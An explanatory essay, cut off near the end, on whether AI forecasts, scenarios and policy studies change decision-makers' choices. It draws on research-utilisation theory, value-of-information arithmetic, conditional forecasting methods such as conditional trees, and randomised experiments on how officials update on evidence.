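# Do forecasts and strategic analyses change what AI decision-makers do?

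## What it means for a forecast to change a decision

AI forecasting estimates how artificial intelligence will develop, how fast, and with what consequences. Strictly, a forecast is a stated probability, or range of probabilities, for an event whose outcome people can later check. Strategic analysis is research that uses a picture of the future to argue for what somebody should do. Foundations and governments pay for both, partly in the hope that AI decision-makers will act on them. Supporters and critics disagree on whether forecasting is worth the money, and they can hardly settle that without first agreeing on what it means for a forecast to change a decision and how to tell when one has.

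### The decision-makers and what they receive

An AI decision-maker is someone who can commit money, rules or research effort on AI. For company leaders, a typical decision is whether to release a new model or hold it back for more testing. Forecasts can inform that decision. *Powerful Predictions*, an undated blog post surveying who uses AI forecasts, gives the example of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The safety policy it describes included informal predictions of how much better a model might perform by the next round of tests.

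Officials and legislators typically decide whether to issue a rule or drop it. In May 2026, technology billionaires convinced President Trump to back off an executive order on AI, according to a story listed on Fortune's *JD Vance* page. Funders decide which grants to make. Staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that supports much AI safety work, regularly predict how their grants will turn out and check the predictions afterwards.

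Several kinds of product compete for these people's attention. In a forecasting tournament, many people answer the same questions, and the organisers report their probabilities and rank them by accuracy. A prediction platform such as Metaculus collects forecasts from its users and combines them into a running probability. On a prediction market, people trade contracts whose prices serve as probabilities. An expert panel asks specialists a fixed list of questions and reports the median answer and the spread.

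Forecasters commonly measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a legislature will pass an AI bill this year, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the bill passes and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it fails. Lower scores are better, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. The score requires a numerical probability, but at a conference session that Harvard Kennedy School (2026) reported, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose tournaments identified the unusually accurate "superforecasters", complained that experts prefer phrases like "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from 20% to 80%.

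The remaining products are longer and harder to score. A timelines report estimates when AI will reach some level of ability. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" framework, for example, bases its estimate on how much computation such a system would need, judged by comparison with biological systems. A scenario describes how the future might unfold, sometimes in several competing versions. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) presents a set of scenarios to British policymakers and carries a notice on the front that it is not a statement of policy. A policy study investigates a narrower question, usually ends in advice, and may contain forecasts. For example, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, studied China's chip industry to project how many AI chips it could make.

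A scenario can present a forecast or a recommendation. The AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025 as a forecast of where AI was heading. The group presented its successor, *AI 2040*, as "a recommendation, not a prediction". *AI 2040* argues for a temporary pause of frontier AI research by the United States and China, Semafor reported. It would be unfair to fault it if 2040 turns out differently. Kokotajlo defended the format in an interview with Lawfare, saying that many plans prove unworkable once somebody works through in detail what carrying them out would involve. By that reasoning, a scenario succeeds when it leads a reader to abandon or repair a bad plan, whether or not the events it describes happen.

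### Three kinds of use

Researchers who study how governments handle social science have argued since the 1970s about what it means to "use" a finding. Carol Weiss's classic 1979 paper, *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (summarised on AcaWiki), described seven models of use. Later writers mostly work with a shorter list, which includes the three kinds that matter here: instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use.

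In instrumental use, the kind most people picture, a finding changes a particular decision. *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization* (Landry, Amara and Lamari, 2001) describes it as a study leading users to make decisions "that would not have been made otherwise". Weiss thought this rare. She wrote that commissioned research can work this way only if there is a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, and an issue that depends at least partly on information. The findings must also be clear, arrive while those people are still considering the question, and not conflict with strong political interests. She called it "wildly optimistic" to expect all these conditions to be met regularly.

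A possible AI example is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that had worked for years on the technical problem of making advanced AI safe. According to *Powerful Predictions*, it turned to governance and public communication in 2023 because there seemed to be too little time before advanced AI for its technical work to succeed. This belief about timelines was the stated reason for the change, but the post doesn't identify a particular forecast behind it.

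In conceptual use, a finding changes how people think about an issue, but no one can trace a decision to it. Weiss called this process "enlightenment". Ideas gradually enter the thinking of officials and the informed public and come to shape which problems and options people see. Partial or wrong findings spread the same way, and Weiss acknowledged that the result could look more like "endarkenment", according to the National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012).

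A forecast may have influenced J.D. Vance, the US vice-president, who told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, and Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, takes this answer as proof that the scenario failed to make a pause look like a serious option. But Washington has treated new technology as a contest with China for a decade, so leaving the question open may mean that Vance had moved towards accepting one. There is no record of what he thought beforehand, so the exchange establishes little more than that he read the scenario.

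Symbolic use means citing a finding to support a decision already made. In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, told a conference on the EU budget that the Commission had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it in 2026. She concluded that the next budget would have to respond fast. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, filed a freedom of information request for the basis of the claim. Combs (2025) reported in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* that the sources were statements by the chief executives of Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI.

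When scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the remark, a spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI the next year and that planning must stay flexible, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. If the case for a flexible budget holds without the date, the date probably did not affect the decision. Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, see a stronger effect. They argue that such speculation has worked its way into policy, and they point to a Commission plan that expects the next models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". Shrishak is a fellow of the campaign group and signed the letter to von der Leyen. The sentence they quote certainly resembles the speech, but its presence in the plan does not establish that the plan's measures would have been different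 without it.

The National Research Council observes that even symbolic, self-serving use of evidence can draw more evidence into a debate, because once one side argues from evidence, its opponents find that evidence harder to ignore. It also cautions that the kinds of use are hard to separate in practice, and that users can seldom say which kind theirs was.

### From question to action

For a forecast to have an instrumental effect, five things have to happen in turn. The table follows an invented case through them.

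| Link | Invented case | What can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Someone chooses a question | Will an AI system complete a month-long research project unaided before 2029? | Comparison of the question list with the decisions pending |
| 2. Forecasters answer it | They say 60% | The Brier score, once the outcome is known |
| 3. The forecast reaches the decision-maker | A briefing note puts the 60% before a minister | Citation counts, readership figures |
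| 4. A belief changes | The minister had thought 20% and now thinks 45% | Surveys, experiments |
| 5. An action changes | The ministry brings a testing rule forward by a year | Records of the decision, with an estimate of what the ministry would have done anyway |

Much of the forecasting world has concentrated on the second link. Dan Spokojny of fp21, a think tank on foreign policy, calls the underlying theory "supply-side": publish accurate forecasts and policymakers will consume them. Spokojny (2022), in *Forecasting in Policymaking*, sets out four arrangements that differ in how much of the chain they take on:

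- In the analytical model forecasters publish and officials read what they like, which leaves officials free to pick the numbers that suit them.
- In the early warning model forecasters watch one danger, such as mass killings, and alert the office responsible for it.
- In the policy evaluation model officials name their options and forecasters estimate how likely each is to succeed. These are conditional forecasts, probabilities for an outcome given that someone takes a certain action.
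- In the decision-making model staff break every proposal down into steps and turn each step into a forecasting question.

The third and fourth models tie the forecasting question to a pending decision from the start. Spokojny expects them to matter more than published forecasts, but he also expects officials to resist them as an intrusion. He concedes that nobody had rigorously studied how well conditional forecasting works, and that the fourth model would require more money and reorganisation than any government would accept soon.

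At the session with Tetlock, Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, advised researchers to start from questions that policymakers care about instead of from the academic literature. A survey by Landry and colleagues gives this advice only partial support. In 1998 they asked Canadian social scientists which of six stages their last five years of research had reached: being sent to practitioners, being read and understood, being cited, prompting an effort to adopt the results, influencing a decision, and being applied. Researchers who said they focused on users' needs were no more likely to reach any stage. Users' receptiveness did predict the first five stages, as measured by an index of the researchers' impressions of whether users found the work pertinent, credible and well timed.

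The ladder also gives a rough idea of how often cited research influences a decision. Of 1,229 researchers, 361 (29%) did not get as far as sending their results to anyone. Practitioners had cited the work of 630, and 460 reported that their work had influenced a decision. These self-reports are generous, since an answer of "sometimes" counted as success. Even so, more than a quarter of the researchers whose work practitioners cited reported no influence on a decision.

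There is little comparable evidence for AI forecasting. *Powerful Predictions* reports a search for policy documents that referred to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. The search found three: a British discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the Dutch government's vision on generative AI, and a European Commission question-and-answer page on the EU's AI Act. The last is the most interesting because Epoch's work may have informed the Act's threshold, the amount of training computation above which it treats a model as a systemic risk. The reference shows that the work reached whoever drafted the page, which is the third link. It doesn't show whether the threshold would otherwise have been higher, lower or absent, which is the fifth link.

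Surveys get closer to the fourth link, because respondents report whether a forecast changed their view. Their answers about what they then did rely on memory, and Tetlock warned at the same session that people place great confidence in explanations they construct after the fact. Experiments avoid this reliance on memory. The researcher shows a forecast to a randomly chosen half of the participants, so any difference in belief between the halves beyond what chance would produce must come from the forecast. But the researcher also chooses the question and ensures that the forecast is delivered, so the experiment doesn't test the first three links. It tests the fourth, and usually tests the fifth only through a hypothetical choice.

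### The counterfactual problem

To say that a forecast changed a decision is to compare the decision with the one the same person would have made without the forecast, which nobody observed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute might have moved towards public communication in 2023 anyway, because AI risk became front-page news that year. Lobbying was a visible cause of Trump's retreat from the executive order, so a forecast supporting the same choice would have received no credit for it. Randomisation can estimate a forecast's average effect on a group of people, but it cannot be applied to a choice that one president or one board makes once. The best substitute in a single case is a document from before the forecast arrived that records what the decision-maker then intended, but such documents rarely become public.

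The comparison is easy in the few settings where a rule connects the number to the action. The National Research Council cites the US census, whose results are used in a formula to allocate seats in Congress. The Council treats such cases as exceptions, and reports an estimate that programmes chosen on evidence of effectiveness made up less than 0.2% of US non-military discretionary spending in 2011.

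Citations overstate influence when the decision came first, and understate it when people absorb a finding without knowing its source. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Studying the Use of Research Evidence in Policy and Practice* (2015) gives the example of a school district that adopts a curriculum unaware of the research behind it. An official who now takes short AI timelines for granted may be in the same position. To detect this conceptual use, researchers have proposed interviews combined with policy documents, surveys, and observation of meetings, which requires permission to attend. The foundation's *One More Take on the Conceptual Use of Research Evidence* reviews these methods.

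In AI, that permission is hard to get because much of the advice is confidential. Open Philanthropy commissioned a long list of AI forecasting questions from the consultancy Arb Research. *Powerful Predictions* found no public trace of anyone using the list, but could not rule out that the foundation had relied on it internally. The Government Office for Science developed its first AI scenarios in 2023 and published them in April 2025, so officials may have used them well before outsiders could cite the full text. The three executives behind von der Leyen's sentence became known only because a campaign group asked for the file.

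## Decision theory: when a forecast should change a choice

Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, has a standard calculation for whether a forecast should change a decision. Doing this calculation beforehand is easier than finding out afterwards whether the forecast did change the decision. The result also helps in judging officials who ignored a forecast, since they may have lost nothing by ignoring it.

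### The value of information

The value of information is the improvement a decision-maker can expect from receiving the information before choosing. It equals the expected payoff of the best choice after the forecast, minus the expected payoff of the best choice without it:

Value of information = Σ P(f) × max E(a | f) − max E(a)

Here f is a possible forecast and P(f) is its probability. E(a | f) is the expected payoff of action a given that forecast, and E(a) is its expected payoff with no forecast. "Max" means choosing the action with the highest expected payoff, and Σ sums over all possible forecasts.

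Suppose a funder is choosing between two programmes. Programme A is worth 100 if transformative AI (AI that reshapes the whole economy) comes early, and nothing otherwise. Programme B is worth 40 either way. The funder thinks there is a 30% chance that it comes early, so A has an expected payoff of 30 and B is the better choice. A forecasting team then offers to study how likely early arrival is. The funder expects the team to report either 60% or 20%, with the probabilities shown below.

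| Team reports | Chance of that report | Expected payoff of A | Expected payoff of B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.25 | 60 | 40 | A |
| 20% | 0.75 | 20 | 40 | B |

With the forecast, the funder can expect 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 40 = 45. Without it, the funder can expect 40, so the forecast is worth 5. With a perfect forecast, the funder would get 100 in the 30% of cases where AI comes early and 40 in the rest, an average of 58. A perfect forecast would therefore be worth 18, which is the most any forecast on this question can be worth to this funder.

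Suppose the team instead reports either 25% or 35%, with equal chance. A is then worth 25 or 35. A is better than B only when the probability of "early" exceeds 40%, so B is still the better choice after either report, and the forecast is worth nothing.

Greater accuracy would not necessarily help. Suppose another team will report either 40% (with probability 0.75) or 0% (with probability 0.25). If its probabilities are reliable, its expected Brier score is 0.18, the same as that of the team reporting 60% or 20%, and better than the 0.21 the funder would score by sticking to 30%. But the two programmes only tie at 40%, and B is much better at 0%. This team's work is therefore worth nothing to the funder, while the first team's is worth 5, although a forecasting tournament would rank them equal.

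Lateness and distrust reduce the forecast's value further, and their effects multiply. If the funder has already committed half its money to B, it can move only the other half, so the value falls from 5 to 2.5. If it also heeds forecasters only one time in five, the value falls to 0.5, a tenth of the original. This assumes that the funder is equally likely to heed either forecast. If it accepts the 20% forecast because it fits what it already thought, but dismisses the 60% forecast as alarmist, it gains nothing, since all the gain comes from acting on the 60% forecast.

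Some distrust is sensible, however. Suppose that when the team reports 60%, AI comes early only 35% of the time. A funder who believes the report gives up a programme worth 40 for one worth 35, a loss of 5. The team has a 0.25 chance of making that report, so the forecast has an expected value of −1.25.

It can therefore be rational not to use a forecast, and even a valuable forecast will usually leave the decision unchanged. The funder who trusts the team completely still chooses B three times in four. If the funder instead heeded the forecast one time in five, an observer would see it change the choice one time in twenty.

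### When precision matters

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately agreed that the plan had about a 30% chance of success, but they wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean the odds were favourable. Friedman, Baker and colleagues open *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* with this story, then measure how much accuracy forecasters lose when they replace numbers with coarser categories.

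They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2015, in a tournament sponsored by the research arm of the US intelligence agencies. They divided the scale from 0% to 100% into bands, moved every forecast to the midpoint of its band, and recalculated the Brier score. With three equal bands, for example, a forecast of 90% becomes 83.3%. The table shows how much the score worsened on average, with the median in brackets.

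| Coarser scale | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven unequal bands, from official US intelligence guidelines | 0.7% (0.9%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% (1.2%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |
| Three bands, like low, moderate and high confidence | 11.8% (7.3%) | 236.1% (54.7%) |
| Two bands, like "we judge" or its absence | 31.4% (22.1%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

At least for short-range questions, these results are strong evidence against sceptics' claim that the difference between a 60% and a 70% chance in world politics is only gut feeling. The average forecast came 76 days before the question closed, so the study can't show whether anyone can make such fine distinctions about AI several years ahead.

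These are losses of accuracy, which can be very different from losses of value to the funder. Rounding the reports of 60% and 20% into two bands turns them into 75% and 25%, but the funder makes the same choices as before and loses nothing. If the reports had been 45% and 35%, rounding into three bands would turn both into 50%, and the funder would wrongly choose A after the 35% report.

The very large percentages for superforecasters come mostly from forecasts near 0% and 100%. A forecaster who gives a 2% chance to something that does not happen has a Brier score of 0.0004. Rounding that forecast to about 7%, the midpoint of the lowest of seven equal bands, makes the score nearly thirteen times worse but would not change the decision of anyone whose threshold is 40%. Friedman and colleagues found that rounding worsened superforecasters' scores by 86% on average for forecasts below about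 14%, but by only 2% for forecasts near even odds.

Precision near zero matters for decisions about rare disasters. A safeguard that costs 1 and prevents a loss of 100 is worth buying once the chance of the loss passes 1%. If forecasts are rounded to the midpoints of seven equal bands, 0.2% and 5% both become 7%, and a reader would buy the safeguard in both cases, although it is worth buying only at 5%. The extra precision helps only if the forecaster can tell such small probabilities apart. For the participants as a whole, rounding the most extreme forecasts slightly improved the median score.

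Friedman and colleagues accept that moving an estimate from 70% to 80% will often make no difference. They argue that officials face so many decisions that such a shift will change some of them, and nobody knows in advance which ones. This argument is persuasive for an intelligence service, which serves many readers whose decisions change at different probabilities and can include the analyst's number with almost no extra effort. It is a weaker reason to pay for more accuracy on one question for one funder, who can first work out what probability would change the decision.

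### Conditional forecasts

The funder in the example could rank two programmes using an unconditional forecast, one that gives the probability of an event without specifying what anyone does about it. This worked because the funder already knew what each programme would be worth in either case, and because neither programme could affect when AI arrived. Many decisions about AI don't meet the second condition, because the action is meant to change the probability of the event.

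Suppose a minister is considering a testing rule to prevent a serious AI-assisted cyberattack. Forecasters think the chance of an attack is 30% without the rule and 10% with it, and that the rule has a 75% chance of passing. If asked only how likely an attack is, they answer 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 30% = 15%. That forecast is low partly because they expect the minister to act, but the minister may find it reassuring and drop the rule, which doubles the risk to 30%.

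A pair of conditional forecasts, 10% with the rule and 30% without it, gives the minister the comparison they need. It also partly addresses officials' complaints that forecasting questions do not fit their decisions. Spokojny suggests including the status quo in the comparison. For a proposal to send American weapons to Ukraine, forecasters would estimate the chances of a Russian retreat and of nuclear escalation, with and without the weapons. Officials would first have to name a goal specific enough that everyone could later tell whether the policy had met it.

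Even so, a conditional forecast need not be causal. Strictly, it gives the probability of an attack on learning that the rule has passed, and the passing of the rule may itself be a sign of danger. Let the threat be high or low with equal chance, and let the rule halve the risk of an attack in both cases:

| Threat | Chance that the government passes the rule | Risk with the rule | Risk without it |
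|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 20% | 40% |
| Low | 20% | 5% | 10% |

If the rule passes, the threat is probably high, and the chance of an attack is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17%. If it does not pass, the threat is probably low, and the chance is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%. Both forecasts are correct, but comparing them makes the rule look slightly harmful, even though it halves the risk at either threat level.

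One remedy is to ask forecasters to suppose that a coin toss decides whether the rule passes. The threat is then equally likely to be high in both cases, and the forecasts become 12.5% with the rule and 25% without it. But nobody can score these forecasts properly unless a government actually decides by coin toss. Another remedy is to ask separately about high-threat and low-threat conditions, which requires knowing beforehand what might influence both the rule and the attacks.

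### The conditional trees method

Conditional forecasts that are not causal can still serve as warning signs, just as a falling barometer warns of a storm without causing it. The Forecasting Research Institute built a method for finding such signs, which McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, describe and test. The outcome they chose was human extinction caused by AI before 2100, defined as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. They wanted to know which earlier events would do most to change people's estimates of it. The method had six steps:

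1. The researchers recruited 21 experts, most of them working on AI risk, and three superforecasters. Each gave a starting probability of extinction in an interview of about an hour.
2. The interviewer asked for events that could happen by an early date, usually 2030, that were at least 10% likely, and that would raise this probability a lot. The interviewee chose the best one and gave a new probability assuming that it happened.
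3. They repeated the exercise for later dates, usually 2050 and 2070, each time building on the events already chosen. The result was a simple tree of events leading to the final outcome.
4. A writing team turned the answers into 75 questions with precise terms. One asks whether by 2030 AI systems will, for instance, freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year.
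5. Eight superforecasters gave each question about a minute, while colleagues who knew the experts' views stood in for them. The researchers used these quick judgements to select questions for a longer survey, in which superforecasters were to spend about 20 minutes on each. A separate group of 11 experts answered three or six questions apiece.
6. For every question, respondents gave the probability of the event and the probability of extinction if it happened. The researchers ranked the questions by how informative the answers would be.

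The researchers measured how informative a question about an earlier event, c, is about the final outcome, U. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. They calculated the distance between someone's present probability of U and the probability that person would hold if c happened, and did the same for the case where c does not happen. They then averaged the two distances, weighting each by the probability of its case, and divided the result by the most that anyone could learn, which is the answer to U itself. This gives a "percentage of maximum". A question that scores 5% is expected to remove a twentieth of the person's uncertainty about U.

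McCaslin and colleagues call this quantity the value of information, but it measures expected change in belief and leaves out payoffs. In the funder's example, the team reporting 60% or 20% scores about 11%. The team reporting 40% or 0% scores higher, at about 17%, because a report of 0% would settle the question completely. The second team's work is therefore more informative by this measure, although it is worth nothing to the funder. The method can identify questions whose answers would change beliefs, but someone still has to check whether those changes would lead to a different action.

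The interview method did well in a small trial at finding questions that change minds. The researchers compared 13 questions from the interviews with ten popular AI questions from the prediction platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 scored higher with the superforecasters than any of the ten. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = 0.025). Among those with later dates, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant. Compared with the platforms, the interviews also produced a larger share of questions about harm from AI and a smaller share about how fast AI will advance.

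These averages depend heavily on a few people. The question about frozen assets and similar restrictions ranked first among the 2030 questions, at about 3.6%, largely because of one superforecaster who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. No difference between individual questions was statistically significant. The selection in the fifth step was also an unreliable guide to the experts' views. As a check, the researchers had included a question picked at random from the low-ranked ones, and it came second among the experts' 2030 questions.

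The same event can move two groups' forecasts in opposite directions. One question asked whether the world would still lack an aligned artificial general intelligence in 2070, meaning a system with broad human-level abilities that reliably does what people intend. If so, the experts would on average have raised their estimate of extinction risk by half, while the superforecasters would have lowered theirs by about a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of an aligned system as a sign that no artificial general intelligence existed at all. If that was their reasoning, the forecast is a clear case of a conditional that is not causal, because preventing researchers from aligning such a system would not make the world safer.

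The researchers doubt whether people can make conditional forecasts well. They say there is little experimental evidence on how to collect such forecasts, and their forecasters' initial figures often broke the rules of probability by making extinction together with the earlier event more likely than extinction alone. Most research on accuracy covers forecasts of up to two years, but these forecasts ran to 2100. The method is also laborious, and experts were much more eager to suggest questions than to rate them. In Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public question series, anyone can forecast extinction, four of the most informative indicators, and extinction conditional on each of them.

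The score measures what someone would learn from the answer to a question, but the answer to a question about 2030 won't be known until then. A decision-maker who must choose in 2027 has only a forecast of that answer, which helps if it differs from what they had assumed. The method is therefore better suited to choosing what to monitor, or to agreeing in advance on what would trigger action, than to decisions that must be made this year.

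### Whether more AI forecasting is worth it

A funder can apply the same reasoning to forecasting itself. The Future Fund, a philanthropy, offered up to $1.5 million in prizes for work that substantially changed its probabilities on three AI questions: whether artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2043, whether it would arrive by 2100, and whether its arrival by 2070 would lead to catastrophe through loss of control. *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin?*, a post responding to the offer, argued that the money might do harm by drawing people away from work on making AI safe.

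The post gives several reasons why forecasting may be less useful than working directly on AI safety. Somebody could predict everything about advanced AI correctly without improving the outcome. The choice between technical approaches to safety may depend much more on whether each could work than on when advanced AI will arrive. Forecasting probably also reaches diminishing returns sooner, because forecasters mostly weigh existing arguments, while people trying to solve the problem produce new ones. Those people also learn about timelines and risks as they work, so some of that information doesn't require a separate forecasting effort.

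This argument implies that the people concerned are already well past the threshold. Someone who would work on AI safety whether the risk of catastrophe was 5% or 50% gains nothing from learning which figure is right, unless it also affects what kind of safety work they do. A commenter replied that the Future Fund was different because it might spend almost all its money on AI, a major change, if a prize-winning entry convinced it that the risk was very high. The post's author largely agreed, writing that more forecasting is wasteful if present estimates already favour direct work and new evidence seems unlikely to change that, but that the Future Fund's estimates might not be in that range.

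The size of the budget matters because a forecast costs the same however much money depends on it. If payoffs rise in proportion to spending, the forecast worth 5 to the funder choosing between A and B raises the expected payoff from 40 to 45, as much as adding an eighth to the budget would. That is $12.5 million for a funder with $100 million, and $12,500 for one with $100,000. For the larger funder, a $1.5 million prize would be well worth paying. But if that funder has committed half its money and follows forecasts one time in five, the improvement shrinks to $1.25 million, less than the cost of the prize. The case for the prize therefore depends less on how good the forecasts are than on whether the funder would move its money.

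A later post, *forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, argues instead from forecasting's track record. Supporters sometimes defend forecasting grants as long shots, worth making because a few may bring enormous benefits. The post replies that funders who use this defence have to stop when the benefits do not appear, and it puts current funding at tens of millions of dollars a year. When deciding on the next grant, funders should ignore what they have already spent but consider what it achieved, because past results help them judge whether the next forecast will change anything.

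Observers can infer more from unchanged decisions when they have watched more forecasts. If each forecast has a one-in-twenty chance of changing a decision, as in the funder's case, ten in a row will change nothing about 60% of the time. Forty in a row will change nothing only about 13% of the time, so a funder who saw that would have good reason to suspect that the true chance is lower than one in twenty.

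## Experiments on officials shown evidence and probabilities

In most randomised experiments with serving officials, researchers have shown them the results of policy trials, such as the effect of a reminder letter on tax payments. A few experiments instead used probabilities about military operations and world affairs, not AI.

### Mayors and reminder letters

The experiment that followed officials furthest, from receiving information to making policy, took place in Brazil, where elected mayors have wide control over local policy. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) worked with a national association of municipalities that holds a large convention for mayors every four years. They randomly selected 881 of the 1,818 mayors in their 2016 sample and invited them to a 45-minute session about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A local instructor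 showed a sample letter, described trials of such letters, and gave a main estimate that they raise compliance by 12%. The other 937 mayors received no invitation.

Between 15 and 24 months later, callers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities and reached at least one official in 81% of them. In the control group, 32% of municipalities sent reminders. Attending the session raised that share by 10.3 percentage points, to about 42%.

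The 10.3-point estimate applies only to the mayors who attended, 37.9% of those invited. They may have been keener to raise revenue than those who stayed away, so comparing the two groups directly could have overstated the session's effect. Hjort and colleagues instead compared all the invited mayors with all those not invited, and attributed the whole difference to those who attended. The implied effect of an invitation is about 4 points (0.379 × 10.3). The 10.3-point estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 21.

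Taken at face value, the session changed policy for about one attending mayor in ten, or one invited mayor in 25. This instrumental use happened under unusually good conditions. The researchers had asked 60 mayors what they wanted to know about, so the session dealt with a decision that mayors cared about. The researchers then chose a policy that was cheap, easy to carry out and politically harmless, and an organisation the mayors trusted hosted the session. A costly or disputed policy would probably have spread less.

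It is less clear which part of the session made the difference. Mayors who attended learned that reminder letters exist, saw how to write one, and heard evidence that they work. Hjort and colleagues accept that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well. They have some reason to credit the evidence, because when officials were later asked to estimate the letters' effect, those in municipalities whose mayors had attended gave answers about 20% closer to the 12% figure. This was true of tax staff as well as mayors, so the information had spread within the town hall. But the callers asked about beliefs after the municipalities had decided whether to use the letters, and some officials may have formed their views by using them.

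The session did not make municipalities more likely to offer financial rewards for paying taxes on time, another common way to improve compliance. That counts against the idea that the session only reminded mayors to think about tax collection.

### How far officials move towards the evidence

In a separate experiment, the same researchers examined the change in belief more closely. At 14 meetings in 2017 and 2018, 764 officials, about half of them mayors, from 579 municipalities predicted how much a programme for young children would improve cognitive skills in their own municipality. Each could then buy the result of a trial of such a programme, paying from a stock of 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States.

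To discourage bluffing, the researchers asked officials for the highest price they would pay to see a result, then drew the actual price at random. Officials whose limit was at or above the drawn price got the result at that price, so understating their limit could only lose them a result they wanted. On average, officials offered 45 tickets, worth about $36 by the researchers' rough conversion, and 99% offered something. Most drawn prices were zero, so 80–90% of participants saw a result whatever they had offered.

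The researchers then described how far officials moved with a weighted average:

New estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × study result

The weight w was about one third, so a mayor who expected a gain of 0.6 standard deviations and read about a gain of 0.3 would typically have revised that expectation to 0.5. For scale, an extra year of high school in Brazil corresponds to a gain of about 0.2. A second study on the same subject received about 30% less weight than the first.

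Whether a third is too much or too little depends on how sure the official was to begin with. Someone who follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, would set the weight at

w = V(own) / [V(own) + V(study)]

where V is the variance, a measure of how uncertain each estimate is. If the official and the study are equally uncertain, w is 0.5. If the study is four times as uncertain, w is 0.2. Hjort and colleagues did not ask officials how sure they were, so they could not say what w should have been.

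They could, however, check whether officials gave enough extra weight to better evidence. A trial in Colombia had 1,420 participants and one in Jamaica had 130. On some simplifying assumptions, the ratio w/(1 − w) should have been 10.9 times as high for the Colombian trial, but it was only 1.8 times as high. For a nationwide American trial, the ratio should have been 38 times as high as for a small trial in Michigan, but it was 5.4 times as high. Officials noticed which studies were larger and paid about 9% more for them, but gave the difference in size much less weight than they should have. If they treat forecasts the same way, a careful forecast will get only slightly more attention than a careless one.

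The average also hides large differences between officials. In this experiment, 28% did not change their answer, 43% moved part of the way towards the study's result, 13% overshot it, and 15% moved in the wrong direction. Some of this is because the answer sheet allowed only steps of 0.1, so a small shift could look like none. Still, if a similar share of officials ignored AI forecasts, making the forecasts more accurate would not influence them.

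Officials changed their beliefs about as much after disappointing results as after encouraging ones, and did not favour results that confirmed their views. In the paper's working version, Hjort and colleagues (2019) also reported telling some officials, truthfully, that recent left-wing governments had backed such programmes. This had no significant effect on officials' beliefs or their response to the research, whichever party they belonged to.

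*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) found a bias towards good news among 400 people, tested mainly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. Only 21% were government officials; the others were researchers or staff of aid organisations. Each participant assigned probabilities to a range of possible effects of a cash-transfer or school-meals programme, which showed how sure they were. Officials expected larger effects than researchers did and were surer of them, although they knew less about the programmes.

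The participants next saw hypothetical results, including one that was two points above or below their own average. They gave good news 0.17 more weight than bad news on the scale from 0 to 1. But that estimate includes some answers outside the scale, which the researchers thought might be slips with the sliders. Without those answers, the difference was 0.08 and not statistically significant. The participants also seemed to pay too little attention to the width of the confidence intervals, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the three main tests.

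Small biases of this kind add up. Vivalt and Coville simulated how a typical participant would update after seeing six studies, compared with someone who had the same starting beliefs but followed Bayes' rule. The typical participant ended up expecting an effect about 9% larger than the Bayesian did, with a 95% range that was 31% narrower. People responded slightly more sensibly to uncertainty when they saw a study's sample size than when they saw the equivalent confidence interval.

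In the part of this experiment closest to a real decision, 308 participants divided a small sum between cash transfers, school meals and further research. The researchers had promised to carry out one person's allocation, drawn at random. The participants saw randomly selected real estimates for cash transfers. When the estimates were one percentage point higher, they gave cash transfers an extra 7.1% of the money. When the confidence intervals were wide instead of narrow, they gave cash transfers 8.4% less and further research 5.7% more. They evidently understood that wide intervals meant weak evidence, even if they did not fully allow for it when revising their beliefs.

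### Officials who learned that their forecasts were wrong

In both of these studies, the officials received evidence from somebody else and had no particular stake in the programme. Briscese and List (2024), in *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, asked American officials to forecast the results of a policy that many of their own states used. States offer savings accounts for college costs, and some add a small deposit to encourage families to open one. With the Illinois treasurer's office, the researchers emailed 150,000 residents, offering them nothing, $10, $50 or $100. The numbers who opened an account were 0, 1, 11 and 9 respectively.

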